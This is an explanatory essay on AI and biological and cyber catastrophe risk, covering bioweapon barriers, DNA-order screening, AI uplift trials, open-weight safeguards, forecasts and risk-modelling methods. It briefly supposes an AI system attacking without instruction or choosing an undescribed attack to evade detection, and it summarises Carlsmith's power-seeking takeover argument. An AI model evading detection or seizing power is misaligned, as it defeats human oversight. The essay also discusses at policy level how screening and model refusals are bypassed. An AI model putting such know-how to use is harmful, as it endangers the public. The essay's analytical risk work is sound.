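SecureBio and RAND studied a 2025 laboratory trial with novices and found that AI models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* notes. Better models could remove the barrier of wrong advice.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to describe the process from beginning to end. At every stage he remembered something else the terrorists would have to know, and he finally decided it wasn't so simple. Veterans of the American weapons program changed their minds in the same way. Added detail made the stories in the flood and war experiments seem more likely because it supplied causes, but here it made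 success seem less likely because it revealed obstacles. Only people who had done the work could identify those obstacles.

### Working in secret

Secrecy makes it harder to acquire these skills. People in a hidden program often can't talk freely to each other, so they may not know that a colleague has already solved their problem. Leaders also choose people they trust over people who are good at the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and that a dentist ran one of South Africa's facilities because he was loyal to the head of the program.

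A group as small as the one in Steinhardt's story could avoid some of these problems, because five people in one room can tell each other everything. But they would know much less than a state program's staff. A capable AI model could supply some of the missing expertise, and a copy running on the group's own computers couldn't report them to the police. This may be the most important way AI would weaken her argument.

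Staying hidden for two years is probably easier than doing good science while hidden. Aum worked on biological weapons for years, and police raided its main compound only after the subway attack. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. It then ran a program with tens of thousands of staff, and Western governments learned its true size only from defectors. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* warns that unlicensed laboratories in the United States have operated until someone found them by accident.

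The group's own mistakes could be a greater threat to it than the police. Hindustan Times recounts that dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, in 1979. Investigators later found that the victims had been downwind of a military plant. If professionals with a state budget can release a pathogen by accident, so can a few people in an improvised laboratory. An accident might kill the group's members or lead to their discovery before the virus is finished. With a contagious virus, it could also start the pandemic early.

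### How much the historical cases can settle

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book on bioweapons draws on five programs. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) lists them as the American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum programs. Only Aum was a terrorist group. If half of all such groups could succeed, Aum would still have had an even chance of failing.

Aum was also an unusually weak test of the scenario. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, only the head of its biological program had any expertise in biology, and it was in an area that didn't help. The group in Steinhardt's scenario recruits people with doctorates. When an interviewer worried that the next group might have a better manager, Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy would hinder competent people too. That is reasonable, but she can't show how much it would hinder them.

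The Soviet case shows that first-rate scientists with good teachers needed years, but also that they eventually succeeded. She counts the Soviet Union and the United States as the only two states that succeeded in developing biological weapons, and calls even their success limited. None of the five programs had modern biology or AI. There may also have been undiscovered programs, and we can't know how far they got.

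### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA with any sequence they specify from companies that make it. Many of these companies compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA and showed that the technology could be misused. In the following years, companies voluntarily began to use screening software.

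AI can make screening harder. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a study in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues, tested whether the software could still recognize dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Thousands of them got through. The researchers then worked with the companies to improve the software, which caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to GlobalSpec. The companies released the fixes before the study was published, so attackers didn't learn of the weakness from it first.

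The whole test took place on computers, and nobody showed that any of the redesigned proteins would work, so the remaining 3% isn't an attacker's chance of success. The repair also deals only with altered versions of known dangers. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which newly invented proteins could be dangerous will be a major challenge.

Rules on buying synthetic DNA are slowly becoming stricter. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers previously vouched for their own screening software,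 but the National Institute of Standards and Technology will now test it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

A terrorist group wouldn't have a federal grant to lose, so the policy will hinder it only if suppliers apply the same checks to all their customers. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that nothing requires them to. Suppliers who sell only to private buyers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to require every supplier to screen. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require this of all companies that sell to American customers.

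American law doesn't apply to a sale between two other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks foreign companies might adopt screening to keep access to American customers. The biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio aims to have more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). That could still leave almost one supplier in five that doesn't screen both, so the plan also depends on attackers not knowing which ones.

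### Detecting an outbreak and surviving it

Screening is meant to stop the group before it has a virus. Barak also wants defenses that work afterward, including early detection, rapid vaccines and better protective equipment. If infections double every four days, discovering an outbreak 12 days sooner means an eighth as many people are infected when the response begins. Health services can gain this time by routinely testing hospital patients and sewage for unfamiliar viruses.

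Vaccines take longer. Britain approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days. A virus that spread as fast as the one in Steinhardt's story could infect much of the world in that time, so other measures would have to slow it first. Barak mentions stay-at-home orders, which slowed the spread of COVID-19 to some extent.

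Protective equipment depends less on knowing the virus. A good respirator filters the air whether or not anyone has identified the virus in it. If a country has enough respirators for the people who run its power, water and food supplies, even a terrible pandemic is less likely to cause the general collapse that Steinhardt fears.

These measures also help against natural pandemics, so they are worth having even if nobody attempts the attack. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers natural outbreaks probably much more likely than bioterrorism, and thinks the United States wasted money on the terrorist threat after 2001. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). People who disagree about how likely an attack is can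 therefore agree on much of the spending.

### Which premises AI changes

AI could most affect the premises about knowledge. It can help with design, explain unfamiliar methods and suggest why an experiment failed, so a group might need fewer experts or less time. It has much less effect on the materials. Somebody still has to obtain them and do the physical work, and living things still take time to grow. Whether AI makes secrecy easier depends on the model. Using a company's model exposes the group to the company's monitoring, but using a stolen or open-weight model does not.

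There is little reason to expect AI to make many more people want a pandemic, but it could raise the number who are both willing and able to cause one. Suppose 10,000 people have the necessary skills and one person in a million would use them this way. The expected number of dangerous people is then 0.01. If AI gives the same skills to a million people, the expected number rises to 1, even though nobody's intentions have changed. These figures are invented, and they assume that skilled people are as likely as others to want mass death. If the people who want it tend to be poor scientists, as Aum's example suggests, AI could make an even bigger difference by helping them in particular.

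AI can help defenders too, for example by speeding up vaccine design. Barak expects AI to favor defenders in cybersecurity, but he is less sure about biology. He doesn't think limits on what models will tell people about biological weapons can work forever, but he thinks they can "buy time" for stronger defenses.

For any given ability, safeguards on closed models help for about as long as it takes open-weight models to catch up. AISI estimated that gap at four to seven months for cyber skills, but it may be different in biology. The White House issued its screening policy 15 months after its own deadline, and the policy won't fully apply until October 2027.

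## How much AI helps people who want to make biological weapons

Keeping AI models away from attackers delays attacks only if the models would have helped. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the internet and other ordinary means. If 6 in 100 beginners complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 9 in 100 complete it with a chatbot, the uplift is three percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

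There are three ways to measure how much AI helps people who want to make biological weapons. The cheapest is a knowledge test, in which researchers ask an AI model questions about biology and compare its score with that of experts. This doesn't measure how well a person could use the model's answers. In a planning exercise, people plan an attack or a piece of laboratory work, some with AI and some without. Specialists grade the plans, but nobody tests whether they would work. In a laboratory trial, people do the work themselves with harmless materials. Trials are the most realistic of the three, but they take months and don't cover buying the materials, avoiding detection or intending to hurt anyone.

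### Studies from 2024 and 2025

The first large studies were planning exercises, and they found that AI helped little. In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, published one in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) report in *Dark Speculation* that an AI model made little difference to the teams' ability to develop viable weapons, but they wonder whether the same teams would later have come up with something deadlier.

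OpenAI ran a similar study that year with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a 10-point scale, answers were more accurate on average with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

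In April 2025 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. Expert virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. o3 outperformed 94% of the experts (METR, 2026).

The scores are low because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct statement and no incorrect one. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time will get the whole question right 21% of the time (0.8⁷). At 89% per statement, the figure is 44%. So o3 may have scored double what the experts did by making about half as many errors on individual statements, which is still a clear lead but a smaller one than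 the headline scores suggest.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Such a score doesn't show whether a beginner with o3 would succeed in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

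The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks, which used a harmless virus and together modeled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The graders didn't know who had used AI.

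Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore good evidence against an enormous effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

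Other measures point to a moderate effect. In the AI group, 68.8% of people managed to grow human cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, or from a somewhat lower chance of success to more than double. They chose this analysis only after seeing how low the completion rates were, so the estimate is tentative.

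Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the last, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The effect may have been small because AI can't teach practical laboratory skill, or because the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' chats and notebooks to find out why. They concentrated on one of the core tasks, in which 56 members of the AI group had apparently ordered the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which seemed to show a lack of practical skill.

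The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people started the hands-on part with materials and a method that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but 21% of the full 56. Rodriguez and colleagues can't know how the others would have done with better advice. Still, their analysis attributes some of the failures to the models rather than to the beginners' lab skills, and models improve faster than lab skills do. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions.

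### Why the results are compatible

At about the same time as the laboratory trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much greater uplift. In this study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on difficult problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The beginners with AI also did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, although the experts had worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

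These two results are consistent. A beginner with a written question can pass it to the model and copy the answer, so much of the fourfold gain is the model's own score. The models often did better alone than beginners did using them. In a laboratory, somebody has to carry out the physical work, and a small mistake can ruin several days of it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

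Beginners also have trouble telling good advice from bad. An expert may notice a wrong answer and ask again, but a beginner may follow it and order the wrong materials. This may be why a model can outperform virologists on questions in their own field and still be of little use to a student.

In Steinhardt's bioterrorism story, the terrorists recruit trained biologists. Nearly all the later research tests beginners, so it applies better to a lone amateur than to the group in the story. Trained biologists need less help but can make better use of it. There was a hint of this in OpenAI's 2024 study, where GPT-4 helped the biologists more than the students, though both effects could have been due to chance.

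The laboratory trial is also out of date. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and most of their work relied on older models. Since then, the models have improved and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, calls for more laboratory measurements for the same reason in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

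### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models yet. The closest substitute is a planning exercise that the American company Reflection AI ran before it released Beam, its first open-weight model. The company recruited 20 people without a science background and gave each five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

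According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The company concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. But the exercise had no group with only the internet, so it could compare the two models but not measure their uplift over the internet alone.

One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI treats this person as an outlier, which is reasonable when calculating an average. But safety testers should focus most on the best performers, because an attack needs only one capable person. The score doesn't show that the plan would have worked, because the experts left several key requirements out of the grading scheme to avoid creating a dangerous document.

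Knowledge tests of newer models suggest that producing a usable plan is still difficult for them. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests whether AI models can adapt published laboratory procedures in ways that scientists needed for their own work. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and eight other models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) found that leading models can do many of the steps in planning an experiment but don't yet reliably combine them into a complete plan. The failed plans usually look well reasoned, and only someone who knows the work can see the mistake. Such a plan is more useful to a trained biologist, who can correct it, than to an amateur.

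Other results suggest that the barriers are getting lower. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an AI model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then did a routine DNA task correctly in all three attempts. The instructions needed some corrections, which the model made as soon as somebody showed it the error messages. A robot like this could replace some practical skill, though a group would have to buy it, set it up and keep it running.

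AI may also make specialized design software easier to use. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose and run programs for biological research. Many agents chose the right program about 80% of the time when the question only described a function, but all the agents did worse when the question came from a realistic project. They could run the programs, but not consistently. Steinhardt's single model that understands both language and proteins is therefore still partly two tools with an unreliable connection between them.

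### The dispute over book knowledge

Skeptics say these results are mixed because the tests mostly measure book knowledge, and making a weapon requires much more. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told the New York Times that the net effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity risk is "relatively limited", according to the Greek news site enikos.gr (2026). He thinks this could change as models designed for biological research improve.

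Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, worries less about amateurs than about organizations that already have laboratories and scientists. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* quotes her as saying AI amplifies the expertise these organizations have but doesn't remove the need for it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some of that work resembles what legitimate laboratories do to prepare for pandemics, so the cases don't prove that anyone wanted a weapon.

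Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that skeptics lump together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but that learning to diagnose a problem nobody has written about takes years. They believe that the simplest route to a biological weapon needs only the basic skills, and that a lack of laboratory experience therefore offers little protection.

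Hong's trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow human cells, a task that specialists had expected to be hard because it depends on practical skill. That supports Jia and colleagues. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and no need for secrecy. A determined group would have more than the trial's eight weeks, but it would also have to find its own materials and connect all the steps into one process.

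The biggest disagreement is over what the simplest route to a biological weapon requires. If basic skills are enough, many people could learn them, and AI could provide much of the missing knowledge. If the route needs expert judgment, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of past weapons programs suggests, beginners will still fail even with better chatbots. Jia and colleagues can't safely publish a detailed route to prove their point, just as Steinhardt couldn't publish the scenarios that his biologists found more feasible.

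### Developers' thresholds

AI companies have to act before this dispute is settled, so several have set thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI first rated a model "High" for biological risk in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. At that level, a model could meaningfully help a beginner create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its model could do this and called the rating a precaution.

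Anthropic uses two thresholds for how much a model can help with chemical or biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. In the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, the company treated CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. The virus in Steinhardt's story is new, so CB-2 is the relevant threshold. If Anthropic is right, its best public model at the time could not yet do what the story requires.

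That judgment rests mainly on Anthropic's own testing, and the company would face higher costs if it decided the other way. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials of earlier models found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a weapon, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. But they criticize previous uplift trials for involving as few as 8 to 10 people. In groups that small, one talented participant can decide the result, as the 56-point plan shows.

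Reflection AI uses a different kind of threshold. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because the model adds nothing material to the danger from comparable open-weight models. This is somewhat reasonable, since withholding Beam would do little good if an attacker could download something equally useful. But the baseline for comparison rises with every release. If each of ten successive models is 5% more helpful than the one before, no single increase looks material, yet the last model is 63% more helpful than the starting point.

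Independent testing would make these judgments easier to trust. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in 2026, partly to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The lab will need to show that it can criticize the companies that provide much of its money.

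### Models that anyone can download

Most safeguards depend on the developer running the model. The developer can then refuse dangerous requests, close suspicious users' accounts and fix weaknesses that people find, but it gives up most of this control when it publishes the model's parameters.

Lee and colleagues found that leading closed models often declined to help or triggered filters, particularly when a task involved viral proteins. But their safeguards have gaps. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses from mid-2025 models. Some of this information was ordinary science. The virology test, for example, leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

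Open-weight models generally refuse less. Reflection AI tested 13 of them, including Beam, on 398 high-risk biological requests. Beam refused 64.6%, the second-highest rate, and ten of the others refused 35.9% or less. Even a high refusal rate is only a partial defense, because users can alter a model they run themselves.

It therefore matters how soon open-weight models match closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models lagged closed ones in general ability by about three months on average. Like AISI's estimate for cyber skills, this figure doesn't measure biology directly.

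In Reflection AI's results, experts scored 21.1% on the virology test questions that don't need images, while Beam scored 52% and the best open-weight model scored 56.4%. So by November 2026, open-weight models led experts by at least as much as o3 had in April 2025, although this comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ. On a separate test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored above 31%, SecureBio's benchmark for experts. One of those models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came out in August 2025, four months after o3. Safeguards that exist only on closed models have already lost much of their value for this kind of knowledge. They may still limit access to newer abilities, such as designing new viruses.

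### What forecasters expect

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how much such abilities raise the risk of a catastrophic epidemic. It defined this as an epidemic caused by humans that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% per year without further AI progress, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the virology test. With mandatory DNA screening and safeguards on AI models, the higher estimate fell to 0.4%.

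Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but o3 seems to have reached it before FRI published the study. Taken literally, their answers implied that the risk was already 1.5% a year. The estimate for safeguards also looks optimistic now, because it depends partly on controls that don't restrict people who use open-weight models.

A later FRI survey gave much lower numbers. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of Hong's trial before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, both far too high. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, predicting 8% and 16%. The groups were small, but this suggests that laboratory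 expertise doesn't make people good at predicting how beginners will perform.

The median forecaster also gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. So these forecasters didn't apply the fivefold increase that the earlier group had predicted, even though AI had since passed the test. They may have decided that the test result mattered less than the first group thought, but the two surveys asked different people somewhat different questions.

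The forecasters also disagreed widely around these medians. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. All of them were counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks. None of these figures is an estimate for Steinhardt's scenario, because 100,000 deaths is far below the 80 million or more that his biologists had in mind.

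Different definitions can produce much higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 272 AI experts gave weapons and cyberattacks together a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, even with practical safeguards. Catastrophic outcomes included those causing more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. By comparison, a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to only about 1.5% over five years. Much of the gap probably comes from including cyberattacks and financial losses, so the higher number shouldn't be used as an estimate of biological risk.

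The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues said that their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They didn't expect such a result soon. After seeing the 2025 outcome, they predicted that 7% of beginners would succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated how much AI would help in the first trial, but Rodriguez's finding that newer models no longer make several of the old mistakes suggests that they may now be underestimating it.

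## Estimating how likely a scenario is

A single number for the risk of a catastrophe doesn't tell readers where two forecasters disagree. A chain estimate does, because it divides the scenario into steps and gives each step a probability. For Steinhardt's cyberattack story, someone might choose these steps and numbers:

1. By 2035 there is an AI system that could do it (80%).
2. If so, somebody releases it as a weapon, or it attacks without being told to (30%).
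3. If so, it spreads to most of the world's devices (5%).
4. If so, people never manage to rebuild (5%).

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700. A critic who accepts the first three but thinks rebuilding would fail half the time gets 0.6%. The critic and the original estimator disagree only about recovery, so they should debate that rather than hacking.

The words "if so" mean that each probability must be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. People easily forget this when they estimate the steps one at a time.

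### When the steps depend on each other

Five independent steps with a 70% chance each have a 17% chance of all happening. Now suppose we don't know whether the world is badly prepared, which gives each step a 90% chance, or well prepared, which gives each a 50% chance, and we consider both equally likely. Each step still has a 70% chance on average. But the chance of all five happening is 59% in the badly prepared world and 3% in the well prepared one, which averages to 31%.

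The chance nearly doubles because each step that happens is evidence that the world is badly prepared, which makes the next step more likely. Giving every step a 70% chance ignores that evidence. The first step has a 70% chance. Once it has happened, the chance that we live in the badly prepared world rises from 50% to 64%, so the second step has a 76% chance. The third, fourth and fifth steps have chances of 81%, 84% and 87%, each assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.

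Multiplying the probabilities of many steps as if they were independent can greatly underestimate the chance that all of them happen. Gary Marcus gave each of eight steps in AI 2027 a 5% chance and multiplied them to get about one in 26 billion. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of very fast AI progress, in which case each step independently has a 50% chance, and that otherwise none of the steps happens. Each step still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of all eight is now about 0.04%, ten million times higher than Marcus's result.

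A critic can make any scenario look impossible by splitting it into many steps and multiplying their estimated probabilities. This method is tempting because each estimate looks reasonable and the result looks rigorous. An event with a 50% chance could consist of ten steps with a 93% chance each. A cautious person estimating those steps may well say 70% for each, which gives the event a 3% chance.

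Dependence can also make a disaster less likely. Suppose an attacker needs two break-ins, and each has a 50% chance of success if nobody expects it. If the two were independent, both would succeed 25% of the time. If the first break-in alerts the defenders and cuts the chance of the second to 20%, both succeed only 10% of the time. Defenders learned from an early failure in this way when OpenAI made its rules stricter after the attack on Hugging Face.

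The best-known chain estimate about AI is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He asked how likely it is that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070, and used six premises:

- It becomes possible to build AI that plans well and outperforms people at important work (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
- Building it so that it doesn't seek power is much harder than building a version that does but still looks useful (40%).
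- Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity has lost control permanently (40%).
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He acknowledges that long chains of premises can bias an estimate, but points out that short ones can bias it in the opposite direction, because a single premise can hide several things that all have to happen. He also treats his result as a lower bound, since AI systems could take power even if one of his premises were false.

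Uncertainty about the steps also makes it unclear how to average. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates put a range on each step of a similar chain and arrived at a best estimate of 1.6%. His main point was that "means are misleading" when the plausible values differ by several orders of magnitude. He thought the risk was more likely than not below 3%.

Suppose one estimate of the risk is 1% and another is 25%. The ordinary average is 13%, while the geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together) is 5%. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* disagreed about which average to use. If the two numbers are the risks in two equally likely worlds, as in the example with five steps, the chance of disaster is 13%, even though one of those worlds is fairly safe. If they are two rough guesses at the same quantity, there is a good case for the geometric mean.

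Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes linear paths to harm, such as a terrorist using a capable model to make a weapon, from non-linear ones, in which small failures feed on each other until a whole system collapses. A chain estimate works for linear paths, but not for Barak's "hot mess" of job losses, small attacks and distrust, because no particular step has to happen.

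### Storytellers and underwriters

Steinhardt wrote his stories and also judged how plausible they were. Carpenter and colleagues propose splitting these jobs between two groups, in a process they call dark speculation. One group writes detailed stories about catastrophes. The other is made up of underwriters, the specialists who work out what an insurer should charge for a risk, and it estimates how often each catastrophe would happen and how much it would cost. An agency then combines the estimates, publishes them with the story and asks for the next one.

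The writers are there to counter what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, people's habit of assuming that the worst event they know of is the worst that can happen. Each new story describes a disaster nobody had imagined, so that somebody can at least try to estimate its likelihood. The underwriters are there because a writer who has spent weeks on a gripping disaster will struggle to call it nearly impossible, while an underwriter who had no part in writing it can do so.

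To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. It treats disasters as random events that arrive at an average rate of λ per year, each with a loss of random size. The total loss after t years is the sum of the losses so far,

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of disasters in that time. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt). If the underwriters expect 0.02 events a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. If an average event costs $50 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. No actual decade would look like that average, since there is an 82% chance of losing nothing and a small chance of losing $50 billion or more.

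The rates of independent disasters add up, so ten scenarios with a rate of 0.002 each contribute as much as one with a rate of 0.02. This makes alternative routes to catastrophe easier to include in the model than in a single chain. Analysts can also use the model to estimate the value of writing scenarios. If those who write none would think of only a quarter of these risks, they would miss $750 million of the $1 billion in expected yearly losses.

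American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the US Treasury asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The request specified the wind direction and the districts the cloud would reach. Nothing like it had ever happened in an American city, but insurers could estimate their losses because they know which buildings and workers they cover in those districts.

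This precedent supports only half of the proposal, because the Treasury asked what the bomb would cost but not how likely it was. Likelihood is the harder question for AI. The bomb would also damage one city while the rest of the country, including the insurers, kept functioning, and nobody has a comparable way to price the permanent loss of human control.

The model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If all of them are too frightened or too relaxed, separating them from the writers won't correct the bias. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the process could exaggerate a risk if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, especially in the first few rounds, when one alarming estimate has a large effect on the total.

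The basic version also assumes that disasters arrive at a constant rate and independently of each other. Neither assumption is likely to hold for AI. If the rate starts at 0.02 a year and doubles every year as models improve, the chance of at least one disaster within five years is 46%, compared with 10% at a constant rate. Attacks may also come in groups, because a newly discovered weakness lets many attackers in at once. If they always come in groups of five, an average of 0.02 attacks a year means only a 4% chance of any attack within ten years. But all five would hit together, which is when hospitals and repair crews are least able to cope.

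Publishing the stories could help attackers, so Steinhardt left some scenarios out. An AI system trying to avoid detection could also choose an attack that nobody had described. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private. They haven't yet tried the process on AI, and they say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to run it.

### A quantitative model of AI-enabled cybercrime

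Cybercrime is a better place to start with numbers, because it happens every day. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks. Each model estimates the yearly damage from four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

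Suppose 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million. The damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises all four numbers by 20%, the damage more than doubles, to $207 million. A company that tracked only the success rate would see it rise from 2% to 2.4% and might think that little had changed.

To estimate each attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They took the figures for a world with little or no AI from threat reports, past cases and expert reviews. To estimate how much AI changes each figure, they used AI models' scores on two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and BountyBench.

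No formula converts such a score into a number of crimes, so they asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate what would happen in one of the nine attacks if attackers had an AI model that could solve exercises of a given difficulty. The experts answered once, discussed their disagreements and answered again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes a procedure meant to reduce overconfidence, in which experts give a best guess and a range, and say how sure they are of the range. A computer then drew values at random from these ranges many times and multiplied them to produce a range for the total damage.

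The AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. A future AI that could reliably solve every exercise raised it significantly further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the models, and AI didn't consistently help either beginners or skilled attackers more.

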